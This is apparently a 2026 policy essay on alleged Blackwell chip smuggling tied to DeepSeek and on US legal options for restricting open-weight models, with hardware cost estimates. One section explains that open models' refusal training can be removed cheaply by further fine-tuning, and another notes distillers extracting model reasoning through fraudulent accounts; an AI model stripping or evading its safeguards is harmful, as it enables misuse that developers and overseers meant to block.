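*Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reported on 26 November that Nvidia sold advanced chips to two Chinese-owned firms in California, one of them a "preferred partner". Nvidia reviewed its dealings with Aivres and concluded that the company met all compliance and export-control rules, though a person with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that some people inside Nvidia had questioned whether Aivres should count as a partner. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. Both companies could be right about the law as it stood,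 because a rule that names a parent company but not its subsidiary permits sales that regulators may not have intended.

### Blackwells in a Shanghai data centre

Until late November, the published evidence about Alice Huang's network mostly concerned older chips. On 27 November Bloomberg News reported, in a story that The Business Times carried as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwells in a Shanghai data centre linked to her and Megaspeed. Shipping Blackwells to China without an American licence has always been illegal, and Trump has said he does not want China to have them, at least for now.

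The evidence came from loan documents. Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from a local bank and offered hardware as security. A serial number in the documents identified the hardware as a GB300 NVL72, a rack holding 72 Blackwell chips. Another firm, Shanghai Kezhan, described a smaller Blackwell server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Jensen Huang once said such systems were too big to smuggle. A full rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

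These documents are better evidence than an anonymous source, because a borrower who invented its collateral would be deceiving a bank. Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

The finding makes the promise to DeepSeek more credible because it shows that restricted chips had reached a site connected to the woman whose companies made the promise. It does not show that any of the chips went to DeepSeek. The quantities are also small for AI training. A developer that wanted 3,000 Blackwells would need more than forty racks like the one in the documents, although the site may hold other equipment that nobody has pledged as collateral for a loan.

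### What DeepSeek trains on

DeepSeek had Nvidia chips long before Alice Huang's companies invested. The Edge Singapore reports that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had collected 10,000 of them by 2021, before the American bans. The purchases were legal, but chips that old would not be enough to keep up with the leading developers today.

The allegation that DeepSeek also uses banned chips dates from December 2025, when The Information reported that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells. According to Asia Business Daily's *Brought in Through Indirect Channels as Individual Components*, DeepSeek had been acquiring Nvidia chips through indirect channels for two years. Suppliers reportedly first installed the servers in data centres outside China, for example in Southeast Asia, and the equipment then entered China as components.

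A US official made a similar allegation to Reuters in February 2026, in a story that ARY News carried as *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official did not explain how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. An official may have access to better evidence than a reporter, but without details, outsiders cannot tell whether the government had its own information or was relying on the same sources as The Information.

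DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April. If the December report was right, DeepSeek probably trained it partly on Blackwells. The Decoder reports that V4 runs on Huawei chips, but that doesn't establish which chips DeepSeek trained it on, because a developer can train a model on one company's chips and then adapt it to run on another's.

The investment by Alice Huang's companies cannot explain how DeepSeek got chips in 2025, because DeepSeek had not yet accepted outside investors. Her network might have sold it chips earlier as an ordinary supplier. But if the December report is true, DeepSeek already had a way to get Blackwells, and the promise in the November report would at most have added to its supply.

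DeepSeek also wants to depend less on Nvidia. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang told investors that training models on more domestic chips was a major priority, and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. In October, The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reported that the two companies were designing future chips together, which could eventually let China build leading models without Nvidia's technology. Until then, DeepSeek has a reason to acquire whatever Nvidia chips it can.

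### Three things Washington could restrict

Even if every allegation about DeepSeek is true, a policy response could have one of three quite different targets.

| Target | What a rule would restrict | How the DeepSeek reports bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips crossing a border | Sending restricted hardware to China | Directly, through the alleged use of smuggled Blackwells |
| Remote access | Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries over a network | Directly, if the investors meant to provide capacity abroad |
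| Downloads in the United States | Americans' use of published weights | Only through the way a developer trained the model |

The promise to DeepSeek could belong in either of the top two rows. China Money Network says American rules bar Chinese companies from owning certain advanced chips but let them lease capacity in overseas data centres, with some restrictions. Alice Huang's companies were promising to break American law if they intended to ship Blackwells to China, but the arrangement may have been legal if they were offering time on chips in Southeast Asia. Her earlier pitch was for a data centre in that region, which makes the legal version plausible.

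A promise of "Nvidia chips" therefore doesn't show whether the chips would be in China or used remotely from there. A politician who wants to stop smuggling needs evidence that hardware entered China, but one who wants to end remote access could use the same report to argue that the present rules allow too much.

When someone in Ohio downloads DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and runs it on a computer at home, no chip leaves the United States and DeepSeek gets no access to American hardware. A ban on such downloads would need a further argument about why a model's history should affect who may use it.

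### From restricted chips to published models

Someone who wants to restrict open models can make that argument, and Moonshot is a better example for it than DeepSeek. In July the US government said that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). If that is true, one of the most capable models that Americans can download exists partly because its developer got around American rules. Alibaba's connection is looser. People familiar with Megaspeed told the Financial Times that its largest customer was Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, but renting chips from Megaspeed would not show that Alibaba trained Qwen on them or broke any law.

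A critic could also argue that publishing a model rewards its developer. American users make the developer better known, which helps it attract investors, whose money pays for more chips. If Americans could not use models trained on smuggled hardware, developers would have less reason to buy from smugglers. The United States already applies this principle to goods made with forced labour, refusing to import them whatever their quality.

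One weakness of the comparison is that making another shirt in a factory that uses forced labour requires more of that labour, while downloading another copy of Kimi K3 requires no more smuggled chips. DeepSeek also earns nothing from downloads under its permissive licence, so a ban would hardly reduce its income. Moonshot's agreements with large inference services make the critic's case stronger, but a government could block payments under those agreements without preventing anyone from running the model at home.

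A ban based on smuggling would also be hard to apply fairly, because officials would have to know which chips a developer had used and how it had obtained them. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwells in Chinese models, so the type of chip may be detectable. But a Blackwell presumably leaves the same fingerprint in Malaysia as in Shanghai, so the method could not distinguish a developer that bought smuggled chips from one that legally rented capacity abroad.

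The best reply to the critic is that the same evidence supports stricter enforcement of the chip rules and gives no reason to restrict published weights. Officials who can prove that a company smuggled chips can punish those responsible by prosecuting the company or cutting off its supplier. A ban on downloads would mainly burden American companies and researchers who had no part in the smuggling.

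Stricter enforcement could still reduce the supply of new open models for Americans. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. Americans would keep Kimi K3 but might wait twice as long for its successor. For DeepSeek, the effect would depend partly on how soon Huawei can deliver chips good enough for training. The chip reports therefore point to a risk to open models from slower training in China, even without any limit on what Americans may download.

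### How officials used the reports

Officials have mostly used the allegations to argue about chip sales to China. The official who accused DeepSeek in February concluded that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China". Reuters expected the accusation to deepen the disagreement in Washington about which chips China should be allowed to buy. David Sacks and Jensen Huang had argued that selling advanced chips to China would give companies such as Huawei less reason to develop their own. Opponents of those sales could answer that DeepSeek was already taking Nvidia's best chips while helping Huawei.

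A person's position on chip sales does not determine their position on open models. Sacks supported both chip sales and open weights, but a politician can just as consistently oppose the sales and support American open models. In their November proposals against Chinese open models, the House committee chairs John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino presented the models as a security risk to the organisations that use them. That concern would apply even if DeepSeek had bought all its chips legally.

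No official or member of Congress appears to have publicly cited the investment in DeepSeek as a reason to restrict open weights. ZeroHedge made that connection itself. The government responses that followed the wider Megaspeed reports concerned hardware. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, and Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said his government was reviewing how to strengthen its regulations on illegal trade. A legislator could still bring up DeepSeek's investors in a future debate about open models, and might persuade more people by naming an alleged spy than by explaining a loan document.

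## Whether Washington can and will restrict open-weight models

By the time Jensen Huang resigned, the federal government had begun to limit Chinese open models in its own purchases, which it has clear legal power to do. Restrictions that cover more people would have a weaker legal basis. They would also be harder to enforce, because the model files are already on private machines. Nobody in office appears to have proposed banning Americans from keeping weights they have downloaded.

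### The House chairs' report

On 20 November, while Huang was out of office, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China jointly published the fullest official case for restrictions. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into products whose buyers never learn where it came from.

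The chairs' examples are Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairs accept that such companies have good commercial reasons for using these models. In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they wrote that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation. Three examples cannot show how common the practice is, and the chairs find that much of it is hard to track.

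Their economic argument is about dependence. They write that state money and subsidised computing power let Chinese developers sell at a loss, and that the developers have begun to change their terms now that customers have adopted the models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), published on the legal website Lawfare in September, makes a similar argument, describing a strategy of giving away the weights and selling related services. But a company that has downloaded a DeepSeek model under its permissive licence can keep using it whatever DeepSeek does next. The company depends on China only for the next version, and the chairs estimate that replacing a model takes months rather than years.

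The security evidence is stronger. The chairs cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack programs by itself, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairs conclude that officials can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Five months is within the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate of four to seven, so the gap may not have changed much, but anyone could now download a model more skilled at hacking than before.

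The chairs also describe attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. They cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool driven by a DeepSeek model. If the chairs are right, the major hack that Lambert was still expecting in November had already happened, and the United States did not respond with a ban. An attack on American banks would probably get a stronger reaction.

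The investigation also drew on a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. According to The Next Web, the agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The chairs write that developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' answers, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on what they extracted.

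Some specialists think this overstates the role of distillation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not think the performance of Kimi K3 "can be explained away by distillation". OpenAI competes with Moonshot, so Ball had little reason to flatter it. Distillation is also a weak reason to stop Americans from using a finished model, because the copying is over by the time the weights are released. It is a better reason to make copying harder. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic did this in October by stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, an ability that had helped distillers extract the model's reasoning.

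The chairs' twelve recommendations are milder than their warnings. Smalley's summary includes a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, systematic testing of Chinese models, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and an American open-weight initiative. It does not include a general ban on commercial use. On the day the report came out, the chairs urged Trump to back low-cost American models, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported.

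### Safeguards that users can remove

The case for also restricting American open models starts with the fact that their safeguards can be removed. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and this training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can train the model a little more, on examples of answering such requests, until it stops refusing. The House chairs put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing power. Uren cites research from May 2026 that found the process quick and easy.

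An open model's safeguards therefore do little to stop a determined user, so its risk depends mainly on how much harm it could do without them. The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly argues that officials should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a developer would publish more of a model if a rigorous risk assessment supported it.

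Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* goes further and argues for a ban on open models that fail a safety assessment. Opponents say that only criminals would then have such models. The essay replies that opponents of gun control make the same argument, but gun bans have improved public safety. It adds that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban could reach all these companies.

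This answer works well for casual misuse, because a ban that removed a model from the main sites would stop people who would give up after ten minutes of looking. It is weaker for organised attackers, because a smuggler has to move guns one at a time, while one person with a copy of the weights can supply everybody else. A ban would also deprive defenders of some useful tools. Uren points out that Hugging Face used an open model, Zhipu's GLM 5.2, to analyse July's break-in, and got through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Although he expects attackers to misuse open models, he opposes an outright ban on foreign ones.

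### Federal contracts and critical infrastructure

A rule about federal contracts affects fewer people than any other measure under discussion, and the government has broad freedom to decide what it buys. Some departments had already banned Chinese models by July, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot, but private companies could still use them.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, went further with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that a main contractor normally has to pass the clause's requirements about foreign control on to its suppliers. The exception is for fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code. Open-weight models such as Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek do not qualify, so the requirements still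 cover them.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir had objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause moved partway towards this by binding only subcontractors that handle government data. It also does not normally cover a contractor's internal use of AI. A contractor's programmers might therefore write code with Kimi K3 even if the company could not sell the government a chatbot built on it. The chairs' proposed bar on Chinese models in federal contract work could prevent that.

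The main legal obstacle is that GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its normal rules, and making it permanent will require public comment. The government relies mostly on contractors to enforce the clause. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), contractors must check their suppliers and report a serious violation within 72 hours. They may not know that a supplier's product contains a renamed copy of Qwen, which is why the chairs want a bill of materials.

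A ban on Chinese models in sensitive infrastructure would apply to private companies such as electricity suppliers and banks. Congress could impose the ban by law, or the Commerce Department could use a 2019 executive order that allows it to prohibit technology from a foreign adversary if it finds an undue risk. The department used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

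Kaspersky's software had deep access to customers' computers and received constant updates from the company. A downloaded model running on a power company's own machines receives nothing from China, so Commerce would need a different reason to find a risk. The chairs suggest that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. This is a sensible reason for caution in a control room, but a court might ask for evidence about a particular model. Officials would also have to decide which functions to cover, since a bank's customer-service chatbot is less sensitive than its payment system. Enforcement would be easier than in the wider economy because regulators know who runs the infrastructure and can inspect it.

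### Banning companies from using Chinese models

A ban on commercial use would affect thousands of start-ups as well as large companies. Officials discussed one in July, but ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), summarising an Axios report, reported that they preferred indirect pressure. The options were procurement limits, cybersecurity warnings and the Commerce Department's entity list. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

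Adding Moonshot to the entity list would not by itself make Kimi K3 illegal to use. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reported that Commerce had considered listing several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, which would have effectively banned American companies from using their models without a licence. But the list mainly controls what people may send to a listed company, not what they may get from it. Zhipu was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, and Americans downloaded the model anyway. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips and might scare off cautious American customers.

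Financial sanctions would go further. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, an American inference company could no longer pay it for a licence. Free downloads would be harder to restrict, because the Act does not let a president restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials", in any format and whether or not anyone pays for them. Congress added this exception in 1988, and judges relied on it in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The Commerce Department's 2019 power depends on the same Act and is subject to the same exception.

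No court has decided whether weights are informational materials. A developer would argue that it publishes them to the world like a book or a film, while the government would argue that people use them as a tool and nobody reads them. Both descriptions are accurate, so a president who relied on emergency powers would be taking a considerable legal risk.

Congress could avoid the exception by passing a statute, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, but its ruling relied on the app's collection of data from about 170 million Americans. A model on a company's own server sends no data to its developer, so lawyers defending a ban on Chinese models would need to rely on the hacking risk or on hidden behaviour. A judge might ask why the law covered only Chinese models if American ones could help a hacker just as much.

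At least one member of Congress has proposed a restriction this broad. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek R1 alarmed investors, the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Congress has not passed the bill, which, read literally, could have covered a student who downloaded a model.

A commercial ban would work well against hosting services and against large companies, which have lawyers and auditors, but badly against a small company that had already copied the files. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a ban would weaken American developers' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States and raise prices there.

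### Compulsory testing and Anthropic's position

In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which companies voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models before release. Officials explained the details to developers on 4 August. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026), the tests are for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and American open models are exempt. Xinhua reported that an open model could still face review later if its capabilities jumped.

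Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety problems appeared afterwards. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the government still had not published the framework by mid-October. Developers therefore have little information about whether their next open models will remain exempt.

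Making the tests compulsory for everyone would probably require a new law. Opponents would mainly argue in court that the government was requiring permission before publication, which American judges treat with great suspicion. The government could enforce the law against American developers, which have offices and money in the country, but it could punish a Chinese developer only indirectly. Tests before release would not cover models already in circulation.

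Anthropic supports compulsory testing, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the reasons in July. He is most worried that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He is also worried that criminals and terrorists will misuse powerful models. Open models may add to this second danger, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But Amodei thinks banning American businesses from using them would not reduce it, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

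He therefore prefers Anthropic's other proposals, which are to act against chip smuggling and distillation, stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and require tests of all sufficiently capable models. The tests would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He doubts that open models favour defenders, partly because he worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

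Critics such as Iaso and Masnick call this a ban in practice, and Amodei's June essay gives them some support. Fiegerman (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models* that Amodei wanted outside testers to assess models and the government to have the power to block those with unacceptable risks. Compulsory testing with a power to block would amount to requiring a licence to publish, which is not a ban if developers can get one. Amodei wants to use the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous, and he mentions research that might make them safer.

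The proposal is hardest to apply to foreign developers. If Moonshot refused to submit its next model, the government could let Americans use it anyway, but then the testing rule would burden only the developers that obeyed it. The government could instead forbid its use, but the rule would then become a ban on an untested Chinese model, which by Amodei's own reasoning would not stop attackers. He argues that testing has to be global and that China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. Without such an agreement, the critics are largely right about Chinese models, though not necessarily about American ones.

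The proposal could also help Anthropic commercially. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle but says it would also suit a well-funded developer, which can afford the tests more easily than a small competitor. Uren repeats an Axios report in which an unnamed source close to the administration said that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies ask the administration to ban open models. The source did not name the laboratories.

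### Licensing publication

A licence requirement for publishing weights would apply to every American developer of open models, including universities and hobbyists if the rule had no size threshold. The most likely legal basis is export control, because posting a file on a public website makes it available to foreigners.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department's demand was a broad and legally bold use of export controls, because someone who uses a closed model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights.

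The export rules generally do not cover software and technology that is freely available to the public, even though publishing weights hands over the model itself. Commerce could write an exception for weights, as it has for some encryption software and for files used to print guns. It has not done so, and recent policy has moved the other way. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how the Trump administration began to withdraw even that rule in May 2025.

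A licence requirement would also raise a free-speech question. In the 1990s, the government required licences to publish encryption programs abroad, and academics sued. In *Junger v. Daley*, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That ruling helps publishers of open models, but weights differ from source code because training produces them automatically and nobody can learn much by reading hundreds of billions of numbers. In a more similar case in 2001, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still let a judge forbid a website from posting it, because of what the program did.

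In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway. These protections usually include clear standards, a quick decision and a chance to appeal to a judge. A system with all three might survive in court if it applied only to models shown to be capable of serious harm. A rule that let an official delay any open model indefinitely, as Lambert fears, would be much easier to challenge.

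A licence would be most effective before the first upload. If a developer published without one, the government could fine it and order Hugging Face to remove the files, but other people would already have copies. The DVD program remained easy to find long after the judge's order. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if officials apply them at the right points. A Chinese developer that uploaded weights to a Chinese website would not need an American licence, however, so licensing might reduce the supply of American open models without making the most dangerous open models any rarer.

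Among officeholders, support for restricting open-weight models comes mainly from Democrats who have proposed requiring federal permission to build advanced models. That requirement would apply to development, before any weights could be published. Nobody in the Trump administration appears to have proposed a general licence for publishing weights.

### Forbidding private possession

A ban on possessing open models would come closest to ZeroHedge's forecast that people soon won't be able to set one up. No existing federal power clearly covers such a ban. The emergency powers Act applies to transactions that involve foreigners, and export controls apply to transfers. Keeping a copy of gpt-oss that is already on a laptop is neither, so Congress would have to pass a law.

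That law would face the most difficult free-speech challenge. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone for keeping obscene films at home, even though it could punish selling them. The Court later allowed states to ban possession of child sexual abuse material because of the harm to children. Tech Policy Press cites such material as an example of something governments successfully outlaw. Supporters of a possession ban would have to persuade judges that a set of weights was similarly harmful in itself. That might be possible for a model that had helped someone make a biological weapon, but it would be very difficult for one that people mostly use to write emails and code.

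To enforce the ban, police would have to find files that fit on an ordinary hard drive and can be used offline. They might find some while investigating other crimes. A general search would require warrants for people who had shown no sign of wrongdoing. The law would also face far more political opposition than a commercial ban.

### State laws

Some of the measures could come from a state instead of Washington, most obviously California, where many American developers have their headquarters. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic misuse, including misuse of modified copies. Supporters of open weights feared that no developer could promise this for a model that others could retrain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 he signed a milder law that requires large developers to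 publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but allows them to release open models.

The difference between the two bills supports Lambert's worry about careless drafting, since a few words about modified copies could determine whether an American company publishes a model. States cannot easily control what a Chinese company uploads, so a strict state law would restrict American developers most. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge in court state AI laws it considered too burdensome, though the order cannot cancel those laws by itself. Most state legislatures were not in session while Huang was out of office, so his absence had little chance to affect them.

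### What moved before and after the resignation

Congress had been scrutinising Chinese open models for months before Huang resigned. The House chairs announced their investigation on 29 April (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). In September Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers et al., 2026), published in Lawfare on 4 November, eight days before the resignation, examines what a ban on open models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

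The administration's record was mixed. It threatened Chinese developers in July, and in August it exempted American open models from testing. The same month, it left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The July threats had led to little. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had neither put any Chinese open-model company on the entity list over the distillation allegations nor issued a general policy on distillation.

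| Measure | Position before 12 November | Change while Huang was out |
|---|---|---|
| Bar from federal contracts | GSA clause in force since 19 October | House chairs proposed a bar on Chinese models |
| Bar from sensitive infrastructure | House investigation under way since April | House chairs proposed a bar on Chinese models |
| Ban on commercial use | Officials discussed one in July but took no action | Reuters reported that officials were considering a disclosure rule |
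| Compulsory testing | Voluntary tests, with American open models exempt | None reported |
| Licence to publish weights | Rule on closed models withdrawn; published ones never covered | None reported |
| Ban on private possession | No proposal | None reported |

Huang's resignation cannot have prompted the two proposals in the House report, though it may have affected their timing. The proposals followed seven months of work, and the chairs had already raised the main concerns in letters to companies in April and July. The possible rule on disclosing the use of Chinese models is the only item that first became public while Huang was away. It resembles the chairs' idea of a bill of materials, so it more likely came from their investigation than from his departure. Officials may have felt freer to discuss it without him, but no reporting supports this.

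Officials could have called for a rule within eleven days of Huang's resignation, even though an agency would need longer to write one. In July, within about a week of Kimi K3's announcement, Bessent and the White House adviser Michael Kratsios publicly threatened action while Huang was still in office and arguing against them. If he had been the main obstacle to a crackdown, his resignation gave them an obvious opportunity to revive those threats, but neither appears to have done so. Trump instead told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His statement makes a general licensing system unlikely while he is president. It does not rule out sudden action against a particular company, since his administration had forced two of Anthropic's models offline five months earlier.

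After Huang's return on 23 November, the White House said it had long supported open models, and no new restriction on downloads followed. The next change will probably come from Congress. When the new Congress meets in January, the Democrats will control both chambers, Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships, and any unfinished bills will lapse. Their proposals on Chinese models could still survive, because suspicion of Chinese technology is common in both parties. In 2025 Moolenaar and a Democratic colleague, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. Compulsory testing has more support among Democrats than among the outgoing Republican leaders, but Trump could veto a bill requiring it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

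Tighter rules for federal contractors are therefore likely in 2027, and a ban on Chinese models in some infrastructure is plausible. A commercial ban would probably require a shock such as a major attack on American companies. Beijing could also reduce Americans' choice of models on its own. Uren reported in July that the Chinese government was considering export limits on new open-weight models, because models that can help anyone attack computer systems endanger China too.

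## Whether people could lose access to the hardware

ZeroHedge predicted a crackdown on hardware as well as on models. The effect on someone who wants to run an open model would depend on the model's size, because a small one runs on a gaming computer while the largest need a server that costs as much as a house.

### How much memory a model needs

To run at a reasonable speed, a model has to fit in fast memory. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Users can round them to fewer bits, which is called quantisation, and at 4 bits a weight takes up half a byte. Multiplying the number of weights by the bytes per weight gives the memory they need:

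- 30 billion weights × 0.5 bytes = 15 GB
- 70 billion weights × 0.5 bytes = 35 GB
- 1 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

At 16 bits, the same models would need 60, 140 and 2,000 GB. Rounding to 4 bits usually makes a model slightly less accurate, and rounding further does more damage. Many 4-bit formats store scaling factors that help recover the original values. These bring the average closer to 4.5 bits per weight, so a 70-billion-weight model takes about 39 GB.

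The model also needs working memory. For each token it has read or written, it stores sets of numbers called keys and values so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made up of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens adds 2.6 GB. One of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, adds 42 GB, which is more than the model's weights need at 4 bits. Many newer models use designs that need less working memory.

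### What the machines cost

| Weights | Example | Machine that can hold it at 4 bits | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano | PC with an RTX 5090 graphics card (32 GB) | $1,999 for the card at its launch in January 2025 |
| 70 billion | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer (128 GB) | $3,999 at its launch in October 2025 |
| 1 trillion | Amazon's Ergo | Server with eight H200 chips (1,128 GB) | About $250,000 for the chips |

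The first two prices are probably too low for a buyer in late 2026, because memory became much more expensive from the autumn of 2025 and shops often sold the RTX 5090 above its launch price. The server estimate assumes about $31,000 per chip, the average implied by The Information's figures for Alice Huang's network. Four H200s could only just hold a trillion weights, leaving little room for long conversations or several users.

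Speed is a separate limit, because the machine has to read the weights it uses from memory for every token it produces. A DGX Spark reads about 273 GB per second, so it can produce at most eight tokens per second when it uses all 35 GB of Llama's weights, a little faster than most people read. Nemotron 3 Nano uses fewer than four billion of its weights for each token, so its limit on the same machine is well over 100 tokens per second. Very large models also use only some of their weights for each token, but the machine still has to hold all of them. A user who accepts slow answers can keep a trillion-weight model in the ordinary memory of a workstation, which costs far less than eight H200s.

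ZeroHedge's forecast is therefore least plausible for small models. Many people already own a machine that can run one, because they play games or edit video. To stop them from running a 30-billion-weight model, a government would have to restrict ordinary graphics cards and desktop computers. Even without restrictions, most private users cannot afford hardware that quickly runs models the size of Ergo or the much bigger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

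### Renting an open model from a host

People who cannot afford the hardware can pay a company that runs open models on its own or rented servers. In *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, Lee (2026) recommends one such host, Maple AI, to readers who don't trust OpenAI or Anthropic with their data. Its $20-a-month plan includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, among others. The $1,999 launch price of an RTX 5090 would pay for more than eight years of access to these much larger models. Hosts can charge so little because many customers share each server.

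Maple runs the models in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip designed to stop even the server's operator from reading what is inside. This gives customers some of the privacy of running a model on their own computer. But they still depend on the host, which can raise its prices, drop a model or go out of business.

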